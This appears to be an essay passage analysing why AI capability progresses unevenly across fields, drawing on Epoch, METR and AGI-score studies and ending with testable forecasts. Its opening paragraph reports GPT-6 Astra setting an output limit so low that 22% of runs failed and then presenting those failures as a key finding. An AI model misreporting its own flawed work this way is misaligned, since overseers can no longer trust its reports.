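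An average of 82% does not mean that AI can do 82% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% in the previous month's round, yet a person would still have had to revise or reject everything they submitted. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, whereas a designer made a simple one.

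The result that no model passed any task understates what AI can do. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If an employer keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the pass rate will stay near zero while AI takes over more of the work. A count of the tasks removed would be a useful second score.

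### Task length in different fields

METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure from software to other fields. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, time horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling every 20 months.

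If the horizons for reasoning and computer use both double every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap between them equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use would stay about 21 to 27 months behind. The horizon for driving takes 20 months to double. The reasoning horizon would double five times in that period, so the ratio between the two would grow 16-fold.

Results from 2026 suggest that AI models have continued to improve at using computers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are the models' own working times, so they don't give a time horizon, but METR had put the 2025 horizon for such work at only a couple of minutes.

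AI performance on long projects varies far more between fields. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model that worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600, on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark's tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on office projects that would take people weeks, built from thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The best-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of them.

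Extrapolating from task length to general ability is therefore risky. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) infer from a seven-month doubling time in task length that AI could be about 200 times as capable as GPT-5 by 2030. They concede that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. Even if it did, a model that can do a task 200 times as long is not obviously 200 times as good at anything.

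### A score for general ability

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce an AI's whole profile of abilities to one number. They count an AI as an AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. They chose ten broad abilities for the test, each worth 10 points.

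| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Seven abilities improved and three did not change. Memory storage, one of the three, stayed at zero because models still normally forget each session. The 30-point rise in the total does not show this unevenness.

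*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still uses the 2025 scores. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar puzzles, as measured by ARC-AGI. If they now earned full marks for on-the-spot reasoning and nothing else changed, the total would be 60%. A model with full marks everywhere except memory storage would score 90% but could not learn a job over several months as a person does.

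The same paper notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities in the theory of human abilities, including touch, smell and physical coordination. This is reasonable for a test of digital systems, but the score therefore cannot show whether robots are falling behind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that the test is based on an outside theory that no AI company can revise, but objects that the researchers still chose the weights and the method of adding up the scores. For example, if the two long-term memory abilities counted double, GPT-5 would score 61 out of 120, or 51%.

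How the scores are combined matters more than how they are weighted. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A stricter rule takes the square root of each score (as a fraction of 1), averages the roots and squares the result. This gives GPT-5 49% and GPT-4 15%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives both models zero because each scores zero on at least one ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages over a range of such rules and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

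Under the "most tasks" rule of Morris and colleagues, a system can keep its level despite one severe weakness, while a geometric mean would reduce its score to zero. The better rule depends on the job. A lawyer can be excellent without any musical ability, but can't make up for forgetting each client overnight by knowing more law.

### Why some fields are ahead

Automatic checking, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward, is probably the most popular explanation for uneven progress. Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra to do best in "verifiable domains", and mathematics fits this well. Freelance design is an exception, because the score on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months even though no program can certify that a client would accept an architect's drawing. Realistic images are another exception. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults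 recognised images from early Midjourney models as AI-made 71% of the time, but recognise those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Plentiful data explains why general knowledge came early. GPT-4 already had 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge in 2023, after training on a large part of the internet. Plentiful data doesn't explain the slow progress in driving, where Tesla's cars have recorded an enormous amount of video. A rare situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, may hardly appear in the recordings, and a car needs to handle nearly all such situations before it can drive alone. Enough data for good average performance may therefore be too little in a field where rare mistakes do serious harm.

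Fast feedback could explain why AI has improved quickly at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty within six months. A field with slow feedback can also progress quickly if someone has kept good records. In medicine, a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a treatment worked, but a system can learn diagnosis from the many old cases with known outcomes. New treatments don't have this advantage because no records exist for them.

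**Developers' priorities** account for some differences between companies. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by field. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. This is expected, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding. Failures to understand a user's request are harder to explain this way, because every company that sells a chatbot has a strong reason to prevent them. Mowshowitz thought the problem had gone away until it returned with GPT-6.2 Astra. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had more to do to make its new models pleasant to work with.

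Priorities also affect which fields researchers measure. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose 11 domains in which they expect frontier AI to matter most, including chip design and finance, and left out government and real estate. That makes sense for customers of frontier models, but if most benchmarks do the same, researchers will know least about the fields in which AI is weakest.

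**Task length** may explain why models do better on some office tasks than on others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which test multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, while Fable 5 completed 3% of the projects that last weeks. However, the two tests also differ in other ways, and the second counts only perfect results. Programming does not follow the same pattern, because models can finish some programs that take them days or weeks.

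The length of a task and how easily its steps can be checked probably combine to affect how often a model succeeds. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job correctly 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it can run tests that catch nine in ten mistakes and then correct them, its error rate falls to 0.1% per step and it succeeds 90% of the time. A programmer has such tests, but someone who spends three weeks preparing a company reorganisation does not find out about an early misunderstanding until the end.

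None of these explanations alone covers every field. Epoch AI's results better fit the explanation that AI ability depends on how completely someone can write down what they want. Physics calculations, programming tasks and basic charts come with everything the model needs, but people judge a research plan partly by criteria they haven't written down. This would also explain how Astra can settle an open problem in mathematics and then misread an ordinary request.

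### Delay or missing conditions

On one reading, the slower fields are following mathematics a few years behind. Computer use supports this, since in METR's data it started far behind and improved about as fast. So does freelance work, at which AI was nearly hopeless in October 2025. Robotics may also be following, since the best Ember-0 score has doubled, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that general methods will soon win there too. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tried to automate part of his own job, and the models failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. On this view, ASI is only a matter of time, because AI will eventually pass the human level in every field.

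The other reading is that mathematics and code improved quickly because they have exact checks, practice that is easy to arrange, and clear instructions, and that a field without these may never catch up. Driving supports this, because it was behind and also improving more slowly. A 100-fold improvement takes 11 years at one doubling every 20 months, and a little over two years at one every four months. Long-term memory is a more extreme case, because it did not improve at all from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65% on Epoch's work, the same as GPT-6 Astra a month before, although it had improved at unfamiliar games. This last comparison is weaker evidence, because a month is a short time and Fable improved a lot between the same two rounds.

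Freelance work offers a way to quantify the first reading. Percentages can be misleading here, because going from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as going from 50% to 67%. Both roughly double the odds of success. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds rose 27-fold, from 0.026 to about 0.7. If they rise 27-fold again over the next thirteen months, they will reach about 19 to 1, a score of 95%. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, but this one is specific enough to be proven wrong.

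| Score to watch | If slower fields are only delayed | If slower fields lack a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | around 95% by December 2027 | gains stop well short, and the remaining failures are mostly in work that depends on taste |
| Time horizon for driving | the doubling time falls towards four months | it stays near 20 months |
| Memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues | rises steadily as models improve | stays near zero until someone changes how models learn |
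| Epoch AI's open-ended tasks | reach the staff standard soon after the clearly defined ones | stay below it while the clearly defined ones pass |

An experiment could distinguish between these readings more clearly than waiting would. A developer could choose two similarly difficult fields where AI has improved slowly and build a good simulator or marking system for only one of them. If progress sped up only in that field, the lack of a simulator or marking system was the cause of the slow progress. If both fields improved equally, adding one made little difference.

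The two readings also lead to similar forecasts wherever developers can supply what is missing. A company can pay lawyers to grade drafts or build a simulated kitchen for a robot, and AI may then start to improve in that field as it did in mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts, but that success in the digital parts will create strong incentives to get past the physical bottlenecks. More money can buy laboratories and robots, but it does much less to speed up research that has to wait a season for a crop to grow.
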